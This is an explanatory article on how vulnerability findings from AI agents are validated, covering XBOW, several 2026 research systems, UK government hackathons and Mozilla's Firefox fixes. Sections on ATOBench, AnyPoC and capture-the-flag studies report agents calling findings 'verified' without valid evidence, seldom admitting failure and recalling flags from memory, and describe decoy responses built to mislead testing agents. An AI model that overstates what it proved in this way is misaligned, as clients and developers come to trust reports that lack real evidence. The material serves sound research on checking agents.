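XBOW titled its webinar *200 Zero-Days, Zero False Positives* but used the weaker "near-zero" in the description below the title. In its introduction for security experts, XBOW says it requires "low" rates of false positives and false negatives before it makes an attack method generally available.

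The most useful document for a buyer is XBOW's *Vulnerability classification*, a page of its documentation that lists 63 classes of weakness and how the company confirms each one. In early November 2026, the list looked like this:

| How XBOW confirms the finding | Classes | XBOW's claim |
|---|---|---|
| A program without AI | 15 | No false positives |
| An AI agent | 39 | Some false positives possible |
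| No confirmation, informational only | 9 | None |

XBOW has checks that don't use AI for 15 of the 54 classes it counts as vulnerabilities, or 28%. They include SQL injection, cross-site scripting and reading files outside a permitted directory. These are common flaws, so the 15 classes may account for well over 28% of findings. The classes that depend on an AI agent include weak encryption, default passwords, exposure of sensitive information and errors in business logic.

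XBOW is less careful on its other pages. In late November, it stated on its home page that a deterministic check, meaning one without AI, confirms the findings in all generally available classes, and that it labels the classes still in preview. But according to the documentation, 35 of the 39 classes that rely on an AI agent were generally available. In its guide to reading results, XBOW also claims "no false positives" for validated findings as a whole. The table of classes is a better source for buyers because it is more specific and less flattering to the company.

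Even for the 15 classes, a check that uses no AI can be wrong, so it doesn't guarantee "no false positives." Dolan-Gavitt gave an example in which the program makes no error. Many home storage devices are designed to let their owner read every file on the machine through a web page. An agent would retrieve the canary and pass the check, even though there was no flaw. Carettoni and Trummer also found one false positive in XBOW's reports.

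### Business logic and the invoice

The invoice in the invented shop shows why some flaws are hard to confirm with this kind of check. Customer A sends a normal request and the server returns a normal invoice. A program can confirm that A received invoice 1042, but it cannot determine from the response whether A was entitled to it, since A and B might be colleagues who share an account. Testers call this type of flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. It is a kind of business-logic flaw, where the software works as written but allows something the business never intended.

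In *Getting to “Should I?”, Instead of “Can I?”*, Muñoz (2026), who works at XBOW, writes that nobody can validate IDORs deterministically. He recalls that he and his colleagues spent about an hour reading public documents and asking around before they were reasonably confident about one suspected case. XBOW's first automated approach had a model list the arguments for and against a finding and then decide. This worked better than he expected, but the model lacked information about how the application was supposed to behave.

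XBOW now starts by having agents log in under different roles, such as customer and administrator, browse normally and record what each role can do. When another agent later reports suspicious access, the model that judges the report compares it with those records. Muñoz says false positives dropped significantly but gives no figures.

The method returns to having a model judge a model's finding, which Dolan-Gavitt warned against, although with better evidence. Another clear weakness is that an application may allow things during normal browsing that its owner did not intend. If the shop's menu wrongly showed every customer a list of all invoices, an exploring agent could record that as normal.

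Some of these cases can be settled with a canary, a secret string planted in data that should be protected. Once a tester has decided that A must not see B's invoice and has planted a canary in it, a program can check whether A can see the string. XBOW used canaries that people had planted by hand to find a flaw in the access rules of Redmine, a project-management application. A person has to make the judgement only once for each secret, before the test starts, and the agent can then make any number of attempts. Agents would need to know what should be secret before they could plant canaries themselves, which Dolan-Gavitt suggested they might one day do.

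### How far a program can replace a person

The case for relying on a good automated check is strong. To confirm cross-site scripting by hand, a reviewer would open the same page and look for the same effect, but more slowly. She would also have to repeat this for every false claim, whereas XBOW's agents can make any number of attempts without adding to her work. HackerOne has moved some way towards this view. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, Prins called XBOW's validators a potential solution to invented findings and argued that the platform should offer such checks itself.

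However, these checks succeed partly because of which flaws are chosen. Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws such agents find vary widely in impact but are all relatively easy to test for and confirm automatically. Prins told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW excelled in volume but not yet in business impact. De Moor disputed that XBOW found only simple bugs.

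A working exploit also does not show whether the tester was allowed to attack the target in that way. One HackerOne programme removed XBOW because the programme's rules did not permit automatic scanners. A working exploit does not show how much harm a flaw could do either. Aikido, for example, overrated the severity of the photo gallery leak. On HackerOne, the companies that received XBOW's reports set the severity themselves. Over 90 days they rated 54 reports as critical, 242 as high, 524 as medium and 65 as low.

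If a flaw has a reliable check, a person does not need to repeat the exploit, but still needs to confirm that the check tests the claimed flaw, the target is in scope, the access is unintended and the severity rating is correct. Waisman has presented XBOW as an aid to human testers, not a replacement for them. XBOW gives clients the exploit, the steps to reproduce it and a full log of the test.

According to the company's home page, XBOW also reviews findings before the client sees them. The page does not specify whether a person or a model reviews them, which a client would need to know before asking who is accountable for a wrong result.

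## Experiments in which agents tried to prove their own findings

XBOW's programmers had to write a check for each class of weakness in advance. In 2026, several research groups tried the more general approach of having an agent write its own proof of concept for whatever it found. These groups also published more than XBOW did about how such proofs go wrong.

### Proofs that ran and were still wrong

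*No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, October 2026) describes a search of about 25 web applications by agents running on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities. They wrote a proof of concept for each one and ran it against a local copy of the application that they had set up. A second round of agents kept only the flaws that a remote attacker could control, which left about half the reports.

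The researchers checked these by hand. They read each report, started the application from the files the agents had left behind, and learned what it was for and how people normally use it. Then they ran the proof of concept, watched what it did, and read the code and any logs. Sometimes they repeated the attack themselves through the application. For some flaws they also repaired the code and ran the proof again to test whether the flaw was the cause, since a proof that still works after the repair must depend on something else.

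Many of the reports were false positives, although the agents had run every proof. Bajaj and colleagues do not say how many were confirmed, so the precision is unknown. The people who checked the reports had also designed the search. They withheld the names of the applications because the vendors were still fixing them, so outsiders cannot yet repeat the check.

The researchers explain that some of the errors were reports of flaws that could be exploited only in the test environment. One such report correctly claimed that starting a GitHub Actions workflow, a set of automated jobs that GitHub runs for a software project, would expose the cloud credentials of several critical applications. But only a developer who already had access to the organisation's GitHub credentials could start it. The agents tended to miss such differences between the test copy and the live system.

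Other claims did not hold in the target's context. In one case, a third-party application had permission to act for two users, A and B, and an agent concluded that A could reach B's data through it. The agent had missed that the business had already given both users access to the same data. The invoice example in the invented shop has the same problem.

Rerunning either proof would have produced the same result and the same mistake. A more realistic test environment might have exposed the first error, but exposing the second required knowing what the business intended.

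The same team had an easier time with operating systems because, for Apple's XNU and the Linux kernel, they could use a kernel version that raises an alarm when code touches memory it should not. Web applications have no such alarm for a broken business rule. Firmware, the software built into a device, fell in between. An agent found blank encryption keys in some Bluetooth code and reported a weakness in the encryption. The researchers told the agent to plan how it would validate its findings, and it asked them to buy a Bluetooth sniffer, which records wireless traffic, and recommended brands. The captured traffic was not encrypted, because the device's configuration never activated the code with the blank keys, and the agent withdrew the finding.

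### When the target's responses mislead

Even in a realistic environment, an agent's only evidence is what the target sends back. Companies sometimes plant decoys to confuse attackers, and these can also confuse authorised testers. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agents cope with such false evidence.

The target was Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop. Each matched pair consisted of two episodes of the same task, each run on a fresh copy of the shop. In the "native" condition, the agent received the shop's true responses. In the "adversarial target observation" condition, a program between the agent and the shop altered certain responses after the shop had processed the request. The shop, its flaws, and the agent's instructions, tools and budget stayed the same, so the altered responses were the only planned difference. Five models (GPT-5.5, Qwen3.7-Max,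 Kimi-K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro) attempted three tasks, with 15 pairs for each combination of model and task, for a total of 225 pairs, or 450 episodes.

In the basket task, one customer could read another customer's shopping basket. The program made the first two such reads look as though the customer had received her own basket, but left the third unaltered. In the token task, the token, a signed piece of data that the shop issues when a user logs in, wrongly contained a scrambled form of the user's password. The program removed the password data from the first token only, so an agent that logged in again would see it. In the SQL injection task, the program made successful attacks look like failed logins or empty search results whenever a request matched its rule. The agent could still get a true response by writing an equivalent request that the rule did not cover.

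An episode counted as a success only if the agent obtained direct evidence of the flaw and reported the flaw as verified, and the record of the run supported that claim.

| Task | Supported findings, true responses | Supported findings, altered responses |
|---|---|---|
| Basket | 34 of 75 (45%) | 30 of 75 (40%) |
| Token | 63 of 75 (84%) | 44 of 75 (59%) |
| SQL injection | 33 of 75 (44%) | 0 of 75 |

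The agents kept testing for SQL injection after the first altered response. From that point they took a median of 14 more actions than in the matched native run, and they took more in 64 of the 75 pairs. Much of the extra work was variations on the same request, which the program answered in the same misleading way, but a reviewer who judged thoroughness by the length of the log would have rated these runs higher. Nineteen runs tried a different kind of payload, another part of the site or an independent cross-check, and none of them recovered proof. More time did not help either. In 18 further pairs with Kimi-K2.6 and twice the time limit, the agent confirmed the injection flaw in the product search 15 times with true responses and never with altered ones.

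Noticing a contradiction helped in the basket task. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max requested another customer's basket and got back its own. It first labeled the result critical, then noticed that the data were the same as before. It requested a third customer's basket, received it, and had its evidence one request later.

The same model did much worse in an SQL injection run. It sent 85 requests, compared with 63 in the matched native run, and then reported a "verified" injection because a search containing a wildcard character had returned results, which can happen without any injection. The shop did have an SQL injection flaw, so a marker who looked only at the conclusion would have called the report correct. But a client would have received no valid evidence of the flaw, and the developers would have had nothing to reproduce.

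The zero for SQL injection partly reflects the design. The program stopped altering responses after one token in the token task and two baskets in the basket task, but it never stopped in the injection task. It is therefore unclear whether agents handle this kind of evidence worse or faced more persistent deception. The agents also had only 40 tool calls for the token and injection tasks and 70 for the basket task. Even with unaltered responses, they produced a supported finding in fewer than half the basket and injection runs.

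The human check was unusually thorough. A security expert reviewed all 450 reports without knowing the model, the condition or the AI judges' earlier labels. Chen and colleagues do not say whether the expert came from outside their team.

### A second agent repeats the proof

One remedy is to have another agent repeat the proof without trusting the first agent. In *ANYPoC*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for bugs in large programs such as Firefox, Chromium and OpenSSL. It takes a bug report from any source and passes it through up to three agents.

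The analyser first compares the report with the source code and documentation, and rejects the report if the facts are wrong. The generator then writes a proof of concept, runs it until it appears to work, and runs it once more to save the evidence. The generator may also give up. Finally, a checker that cannot see the generator's reasoning works out the observable signal the bug should produce, such as a particular error. It copies the proof into a fresh workspace, runs it and looks for that signal. Its instructions are to trust its own run over the generator's evidence, and to reject any proof that depends on conditions no real user or attacker could create.

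In one case, a report claimed that a program would cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits and cause an overflow. The checker expected a standard error-detection tool to raise an alarm. It ran the proof in several settings, saw no alarm and rejected the claim.

Zhao and colleagues tested AnyPoC on 192 bug reports, half of them true and half false. In each half, a language model had written 48 reports and people had written the other 48. The researchers compared AnyPoC with two ordinary programming agents, Claude Code on Opus 4.5 and Codex on GPT-5.2-Codex, and ran it on the same two models. They judged every proof by hand, accepting it only if it triggered the bug in the actual program and produced concrete evidence, such as a crash or a difference between two runs. They rejected scripts that only imitated the program, proofs that needed an unrealistic set-up for a bug reachable in normal use,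 and errors unrelated to the bug.

| System | True reports given a valid proof (of 96) | True reports rejected (of 96) | False reports rejected (of 96) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 62 | 28 | 82 |
| Codex | 47 | 9 | 14 |
| AnyPoC, same model | 61 | 33 | 92 |

In all the remaining cases, the system produced an invalid proof. The ordinary agents almost never reported that they had failed to prove a finding. Claude Code produced 186 proofs for 192 reports, but only 43 of them (23%) were valid. With AnyPoC, the same model produced 82 proofs, of which 62 (76%) were valid. AnyPoC roughly doubled the cost per report, from $2.42 to $5.02. Running Claude Code twice cost about the same but left 366 proofs for a person to sort through.

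The improvement came with many more false negatives. AnyPoC rejected 28 or 33 of the 96 true reports, depending on the model, so a project that discarded every report AnyPoC rejected would lose about three in ten real bugs.

The test set also favoured AnyPoC because the 48 false reports written by a model were a sample of those AnyPoC had already rejected earlier. However, AnyPoC also rejected 40 and 47 of the 48 false reports written by people, while the ordinary agents rejected 3 and 8, so most of its advantage appears genuine. It was weaker on true reports written by people, producing valid proofs for only about half of them.

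Rerunning the proof accounted for little of the filtering. On average, the analyser made 72% of the correct rejections, before any proof existed, and the checker made 7.5%. The checker received only reports that had passed the other two agents, so its small share does not mean it is useless. But the figures largely measure how well a model can find mistakes by reading code.

Half the reports in the test were true, a far higher share than in practice. When Zhao and colleagues used AnyPoC to look for new bugs in 12 programs, about 2,700 candidate reports led to 121 real new bugs, or roughly one in 22. If one report in 20 were real and the error rates from the test still applied, the Claude version of AnyPoC would pass about 32 real bugs and 139 false reports out of 1,000, a precision of 19%. The Codex version would pass about 32 real bugs and 40 false reports, a precision of 45%. Claude Code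 alone would do far worse, passing about 22 real bugs with valid proofs and 910 false reports. A person would still have to check AnyPoC's results. In the actual search, three of the researchers sorted them.

Developers of the 12 programs then provided a more independent check. They confirmed 108 of the 121 bugs, fixed 92 and adopted 46 of the proofs as permanent tests. The bugs ranged from logic errors to security vulnerabilities, and two received CVE numbers. One proof showed that Firefox took 165 milliseconds to do a calculation that should have taken about 5. The proof convincingly demonstrates a real bug, but it would be wrong to report that bug as a vulnerability.

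### Planted secrets and how agents reach them

In AnyPoC, a model still makes the final decision. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that leaves that decision to an automated validator, much as XBOW does with its canaries. One agent plans several possible attacks, and other agents try them in parallel and submit any evidence to the validator, which runs beside the target on a separate machine. The validator compares the evidence with secrets planted there, or waits for a connection that only the target could make. It reports whether the evidence matched but never reveals the secret. If a submission passes, another agent writes a script that repeats the attack. If the attacks fail, a further agent summarises what went wrong for the next round of planning.

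The validator covers eight effects, including reading a protected file, changing a database record, gaining administrator rights and running commands on the server. It does not cover cross-site scripting or attacks that only make a service unavailable.

One of the published scripts shows why the agents do not decide whether their own findings are proven. The script reports failure if the target's response contains a particular error message, and success for any other response, including ones it does not recognise. Its result is therefore almost worthless, and the real evidence is the connection the target opened to the validator's machine.

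Oke and colleagues measured how accurately agents judge their own exploits, using three models (Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi-K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5) and small artificial test programs with known flaws. When the agents in the full system decided for themselves, their claims had a precision of 42%, compared with 19% for a simpler single agent with the same tools. The paper reports 100% precision with the validator "by construction", because a claim counts as an exploit when the validator accepts it. That figure therefore does not measure the validator's own error rate.

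The harder test used 25 publicly known flaws in real web applications, with GLM-5 doing the planning. Ulysses proved 10 of them when it received the facts in the public advisory, such as the type of flaw and the affected component, but no instructions for the attack. Four of those 10 had no public exploit before. It proved 4 with only the source code and the running application, and 3 with the output of a static-analysis tool. Each target had only one run in each condition, so the difference between 3 and 4 may be chance. The researchers inspected and re-ran every script, without outside review.

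Ulysses failed to prove 15 of the 25 real flaws even when told roughly where to look. In rConfig, a network-management application, it found the vulnerable code without any hints but failed to establish that an attacker could reach it, because a protective component in neighbouring code misled it. An agent's failure to prove a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is absent.

As with XBOW's canaries, an agent can set out to prove one weakness and obtain the secret through another. When Oke and colleagues wanted the agent to exploit a particular flaw, they checked that the successful request matched the affected page, the type of attack and the required login. They did not check this when the agent worked without hints, because any genuine exploit then counted as a discovery. Confusing the two weaknesses could lead a client's developers to repair the one named in the report and leave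 the other open.

Knowing how an agent reached a secret requires a record of the whole run. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines such records for 1,435 attempts by six models at 240 capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which a contestant proves success by submitting a secret string, the flag. Depending on the set of challenges, only 62% to 87% of the recovered flags came after a demonstrated exploit. In other cases, the agent had found the flag exposed, remembered it from training, or produced it without visible support.

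In 127 of the suspicious cases, the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the model had legitimately worked it out in 115 of these and remembered it in 9. Freshly generated secrets, like those in Ulysses, prevent a model from answering from memory, but they can still be exposed by accident.

Judging whether a flag is supported requires the full record, not just the command that first displayed it. Milner and colleagues tried a simple detector that classified that command. It raised an alarm on 28% of the flags backed by a demonstrated exploit and 29% of the unsupported ones, so it did not distinguish between them. The same command may be the last step of a careful analysis or a lucky search through a file, depending on what came before.

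### Language models as judges of proof

Planted secrets work only when success has an effect that a program can observe. Otherwise, a model can read the evidence and decide whether the attempt succeeded. Kanchi, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software*, measured how reliable such decisions are with a system called PoVSmith.

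Developers often build applications on libraries with known flaws and want to know whether an attacker can exploit those flaws through the application. In PoVSmith, Codex finds a route from the application to the flawed part of the library and writes a test, modeled on an existing one that demonstrates the flaw in the library alone. A script compiles and runs the new test. GPT-5.1 then classifies the attack as successful or not, based on the test and the log.

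Kanchi and colleagues obtained 152 tests for 33 Java applications. Two of the researchers separately examined each test, sometimes stepping through the program line by line, and a third settled disagreements. They concluded that 84 tests (55%) demonstrated the flaw.

| GPT-5.1's verdict | Flaw demonstrated | Flaw not demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 69 | 34 |
| No or unknown | 15 | 34 |

GPT-5.1 judged the tests correctly 68% of the time and reported "high" confidence in every case. Genuine demonstrations made up 55% of the 152 tests and 67% of those GPT-5.1 approved, a small gain for a stage meant to protect developers from bad tests. Codex was less accurate when it judged its own tests, at 62%.

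One failed test produced misleading evidence. The flaw was in Fastjson, a library for reading data, and could let an attacker run code. Codex wrote a test that passed suitable input to the application but then only looked up the library's version number. If the version was old enough, the test stopped with the message "Vulnerable fastjson version detected". The log therefore contained an error naming the right library, although no attack had taken place and the test had only confirmed something the developers already knew.

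PoVSmith's judge, GPT-5.1, could only read the test and its log, while AnyPoC's checker could rerun the proof and try different settings, and had to name the expected signal before its own run. PoVSmith's logs were also harder to interpret because some tests indicated success by failing and others by passing. These differences may explain part of AnyPoC's better results, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

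Model judges did better in the studies of whole runs. Milner and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol as judges, and security researchers then judged 92 of the cases again without seeing the models' verdicts. The researchers agreed with 93.5% of the verdicts that an exploit was genuine and 86.7% of the verdicts that it was undemonstrated. The model judges had a complete record and a written definition of each verdict. A weakness of the study is that Claude Opus 4.8 was also one of the models under test.

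In ATOBench, two judges running on GLM-5.2 gave the same labels for 416 of the 450 reports. Their agreement is weak evidence that the labels were right, because both judges were the same model and GLM-5.2 was also one of the models being tested. The human expert's review is better evidence. A company that relies on a model to confirm findings could similarly have people judge a sample again, without seeing the model's answers, and publish how often they agreed with the model.

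### What a successful proof establishes

A buyer who hears that an agent "proved" a finding needs to know which question the proof answered.

| Design | Did the code run? | Did the named flaw cause the result? | Does the flaw matter in the real system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web application search, Bajaj and colleagues | Yes, on a copy the agents set up | People decided, sometimes by repairing the code and running the proof again | People decided after studying the application |
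| AnyPoC, Zhao and colleagues | Yes, and a second agent ran it again | The second agent looked for an expected signal | The second agent considered whether the conditions were realistic; developers decided |
| Ulysses, Oke and colleagues | Yes, with an effect on the target | Checked only when the researchers specified the flaw | Not measured |
| PoVSmith, Kanchi and colleagues | Usually, since 141 of 152 tests compiled | GPT-5.1 decided, with 68% accuracy | Not measured |

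ATOBench measures whether an agent's report is based on what the agent observed. It does not fit in the table because its designers already knew that the flaws were real.

The first question is the easiest to automate, but its answer is the least informative. In PoVSmith, 141 tests compiled but only 84 demonstrated the flaw. The most direct way to answer the second question is to repair the suspected code and repeat the proof, as Bajaj and colleagues did for some of their reports. An agent could do much of this work if somebody confirms that the repair changed only the suspected weakness and did not break the feature.

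None of the automated systems could settle the third question by running more code. The GitHub workflow would have exposed the credentials, and the report correctly explained how. The finding was still a false positive because the only people who could start the workflow already had the access an attacker would need.

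## UK government trials and Firefox: human review of findings in large numbers

In 2026, UK government staff found a vulnerable GitHub workflow in the code for an important government digital service. It was much like the workflow behind Bajaj and colleagues' false positive, except that outsiders could start it. Anyone could post a specially written comment on a proposed code change, and the workflow would copy text from the comment into a deployment step and run it. GitHub normally restricts workflows on changes from unknown contributors, but the restriction did not apply here because the comment triggered the workflow. An attacker could have stolen the workflow's access token and perhaps used it to tamper with the code.

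A model could write nearly identical reports about the two workflows. To tell the workflows apart, someone has to find out who can start each one, which takes time. The government workflow was one of 407 findings from a single month, according to the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

### A month of government hackathons

The Centre is a partnership between the UK's technology department and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the public authority on computer security. At its weekly hackathons, teams from nine government organisations used frontier models, the most capable AI models available, to search the government's public code for vulnerabilities. Specialists from the NCSC and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests such models, worked with the teams. *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026) reported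 the results on 15 June.

Public code suited a trial because departments had already reviewed it for publication, so they could send it to an AI company with little further vetting. But source code often doesn't show how a department has configured the running service or what other protections the service has, so a reviewer has to look beyond the code to judge whether a flaw matters.

Each team built its own tools. One passed every repository through six AI stages (triage, validation, auditing, tracing, judging and summarising), and each stage challenged the previous one's output. In one case, an agent lowered a finding's rating after identifying a backup mechanism. A team member then checked every line, verified again that the weakness was exposed, and dealt with the false positives.

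Another team began with ordinary scanners, including Gitleaks, which looks for passwords and keys left in code, and Semgrep, which looks for risky patterns. The scanners produced a ranked list of leads. In separate stages, models then followed up the leads in the source code, tried to combine weaknesses into a single attack, and judged whether each finding was viable. Another department turned an audit of hundreds of services into five reusable sets of instructions, so that different staff would search in the same way.

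Narrow steps like these let the person at the end of the process see which stage introduced the claim that an outsider could reach the flaw, and check that claim. The Centre concluded that this structure mattered more than the choice of model. The trial is weak evidence for that, because the teams had different code, tools and people, and the Centre published no results by team.

The teams spent £13,000 on tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for), or about £32 per finding. Departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The Centre does not say how many candidates reviewers rejected, so the precision is unknown. The 407 include weaknesses that departments already knew about and had contained by other means.

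### What a filter saves and what it loses

The Centre found that agents generated candidates far faster than people could validate them, so triage, the work of sorting and checking candidates, became the bottleneck. This can happen even when the number of candidates is not very large. Suppose a department's agents produce 600 candidates, of which 120 are real. Reviewing all 600 at 45 minutes each would take one person 450 hours, or about twelve weeks.

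Now add an automatic filter that removes 80% of the 480 false candidates and, by mistake, 10% of the real ones.

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates to review | 600 | 204 |
| Real flaws among them | 120 | 108 |
| Reviewer-hours | 450 | 153 |
| Real flaws discarded unseen | 0 | 12 |

The filter is well worth using if the department has only 153 hours for review. In that time, a reviewer would see 108 real flaws with the filter, compared with about 41 if she checked 204 unfiltered candidates picked at random. If the department has 450 hours, however, twelve real flaws are a lot to lose for convenience.

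The twelve lost flaws could still include the worst ones. A filter that requires proof will tend to discard flaws that are hard to prove, such as broken business rules. The department could send any candidate that would be critical if true to a person, even if it lacks proof.

The 45 minutes per finding is an assumption. Carettoni and Trummer checked a second finding with the same cause much faster than the first, so grouping candidates by cause can save a lot of time without discarding any. Each curl report took up more of people's time because several maintainers worked on it. Even at 45 minutes each, reviewing the government's 407 findings would take about 305 hours. At an assumed £50 an hour, that would cost over £15,000, which is more than the tokens cost. This estimate excludes the work on rejected candidates and repairs.

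In Help Net Security's *The AI security question leaders should be asking instead* (2026), Frederic Bull, security officer at the software company Gremlin, describes handling about nine times as many vulnerabilities with the same staff. If each vulnerability had previously taken 45 minutes, the same staff hours would now allow five minutes for each. Either tools now do most of the work or the checks have become much shorter. Bull now prefers to hire people with enough experience to catch AI output that is confident but wrong. An experienced reviewer with five minutes and no access to the system can do little more than approve what she reads, and she may still be blamed if it is wrong.

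### The NCSC's ten questions

The NCSC published *10 questions to ask when using AI models to find vulnerabilities* on 11 May 2026. The questions start with what an organisation wants to achieve and whether AI is the best way to achieve it. According to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC warned that finding vulnerabilities could make security worse without a process for ranking and fixing them. It recommended starting with systems that outsiders can reach and checking results through both AI and human review.

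The NCSC also advised against judging success by the number of findings. More than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVE numbers in 2025, while the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities gained about 400, of which around 40 were unknown to defenders when attackers first used them. These figures give a team deciding which published flaws to patch a strong reason to start with the exploited ones. They are less helpful for a department's own code, such as a private booking system, because CVE mostly covers software that many organisations use, and nobody else will warn the department that attackers have found a flaw in its own system.

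Other questions are about the risks of the search itself, such as what the model may access, whether it can interact with live systems, how long the provider keeps the data, and which country's laws apply. A department that sends unpublished code to a model may create a more serious problem than the vulnerability it finds.

In June, New Zealand's NCSC gave similar advice in *Frontier AI* (2026), which calls for a process to filter out false positives and suggests that people with experience in security or in the system concerned should guide and validate the search. Knowledge of the system is especially useful for a case like the invoice. The UK's NCSC later advised that higher-risk uses of AI agents should have human oversight and that named individuals or groups should be responsible for what the agents do, DIGIT reported.

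### What Mozilla counted among the 271 in Firefox

Mozilla had a much larger set of findings. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes its April announcement that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 vulnerabilities, of which 14 were high-severity, according to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*.

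Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that the 271 are individual bugs credited to the model and fixed in Firefox 150. In its public advisories, Mozilla groups bugs that its own staff find under shared CVE numbers. Firefox 150 had three of these, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. Their total of 316 is higher than 271 because the groups include bugs that staff found by other means.

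Each search began with a simple instruction to find a bug in a particular part of the code and build a test case for it, which the system then ran. In earlier years, Mozilla had tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, mostly to read code without running it, but stopped because there were too many false positives. The new system also used Mozilla's existing tools for fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs to make it fail. One of the published bugs can be triggered by a very small web page containing a table with more than 65,535 rows. The row count overflows the space that Firefox reserved for it, a fault that years of fuzzing had missed.

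Some tests rest on assumptions that readers need to know. Firefox runs a web page's code in a restricted process called a sandbox, so that a malicious page cannot take over the whole browser. To test for escapes from the sandbox, Mozilla assumed that an attacker already controlled that process, and let the model alter Firefox's own code there to imitate this. The assumption is reasonable because attackers do combine flaws, but such a test proves only one part of an attack. In another published case, the attacker would also need a flaw in an image decoder, and nobody had found one.

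Firefox's own engineers sorted the reports and fixed the bugs, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. This is fairly good evidence that the bugs were real, since accepting each one created work for the engineers. However, the engineers were also promoting a successful collaboration with Anthropic. Mozilla made a sample of twelve reports public much earlier than usual, so outsiders can examine those, but it called the selection "somewhat arbitrary". It doesn't say how many candidates were rejected, so the precision of its system is unknown too.

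| Mozilla's rating | Bugs | What the rating means |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 (66%) | Normal use, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug |
| Moderate | 80 (30%) | The victim would have to take unusual and complex steps |
| Low | 11 (4%) | The bug is a nuisance but far from harming users |

Mozilla generally rates a bug "high" based on symptoms, without first building an exploit. One such symptom is an alarm from AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. Mozilla assumes that an attacker could exploit the fault with enough effort. This avoids dismissing a dangerous bug because nobody managed to exploit it, and it leaves engineers more time for repairs. But most bugs rated "high" could not compromise Firefox on their own. curl's maintainers call a flaw a vulnerability only if it would endanger a real application, so Mozilla's 271 findings cannot be compared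 directly with the few AI findings that curl's maintainers confirmed.

The method suits a browser maker that can repair its own code and use AddressSanitizer to detect the most common serious faults. The government teams had neither advantage to the same degree. AddressSanitizer cannot detect that a workflow lets outsiders start it, and a department that has to negotiate each repair with a supplier would want stronger evidence of harm first.

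Mozilla also partly disagrees with the Coordination Centre about models. It found that better models improved the whole process, from finding a bug to building the test and explaining the consequences. Both could be right, because the Centre compared models that were all near the frontier, whereas Mozilla described successive upgrades. Mozilla's figures of 22 and 271 are a poor measure of the difference better models made, because its own system also changed between the two.

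There were so many reproducible tests that repairs took up much of the staff's time. Mozilla shipped 20 to 30 Firefox security fixes in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026. Of the 423, 271 were the announced bugs, 41 came from outside reporters, and Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview in other releases. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bugs that an "elite human researcher" could not have found. Few organisations could pay such researchers to find several hundred bugs in a few weeks.

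### How practitioners say they check

*Software Vulnerability Management in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Kholoosi, Le and Babar, 2025) reports a survey of 60 security practitioners in 27 countries, conducted between March and May 2025. Of the 51 who used AI tools for vulnerability management, 80% treated the output mainly as recommendations that a person still had to validate. Another 14% used it to supplement other methods without directly affecting decisions, and 6% let it make decisions with little oversight.

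Their checks varied a great deal, though all of them could truthfully say that a human had reviewed the finding. Some reproduced the exploit before acting on a finding, compared the claim with official documentation, or ran a second tool. One respondent's team reviewed every output before anyone used it. Another respondent trusted an answer to a limited extent if it made sense, "just based on my feelings".

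The survey records what people said they did, and they may be less careful in practice. Kholoosi and colleagues recruited through a freelancing website, and 27% of the respondents worked in organisations of ten people or fewer, so the percentages may not hold for large companies. The researchers also had to check the responses for AI output. They excluded 7 of the 67, including three that contained long paragraphs in flawless English and were completed in about 15 minutes, when the survey usually took 35.

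Klemmer and colleagues interviewed 27 professionals for *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) and found that they distrusted AI suggestions but checked them in much the same way as human-written code. This habit is risky for security findings because a model can describe in detail a crash that nobody has seen.

### Why a reviewer may approve a wrong answer

Automation bias is undue trust in a machine's output. It can lead people to follow wrong advice even when they have the knowledge and evidence to reject it. Experiments in other fields have measured it more directly than security experiments have.

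In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast X-rays on a standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
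|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Bull's preference for experienced staff is therefore sensible but unlikely to be enough. A security reviewer has an advantage over a radiologist reading a single image, because she can run the attack again. If she reads only the report and the log, her position is much like the radiologist's.

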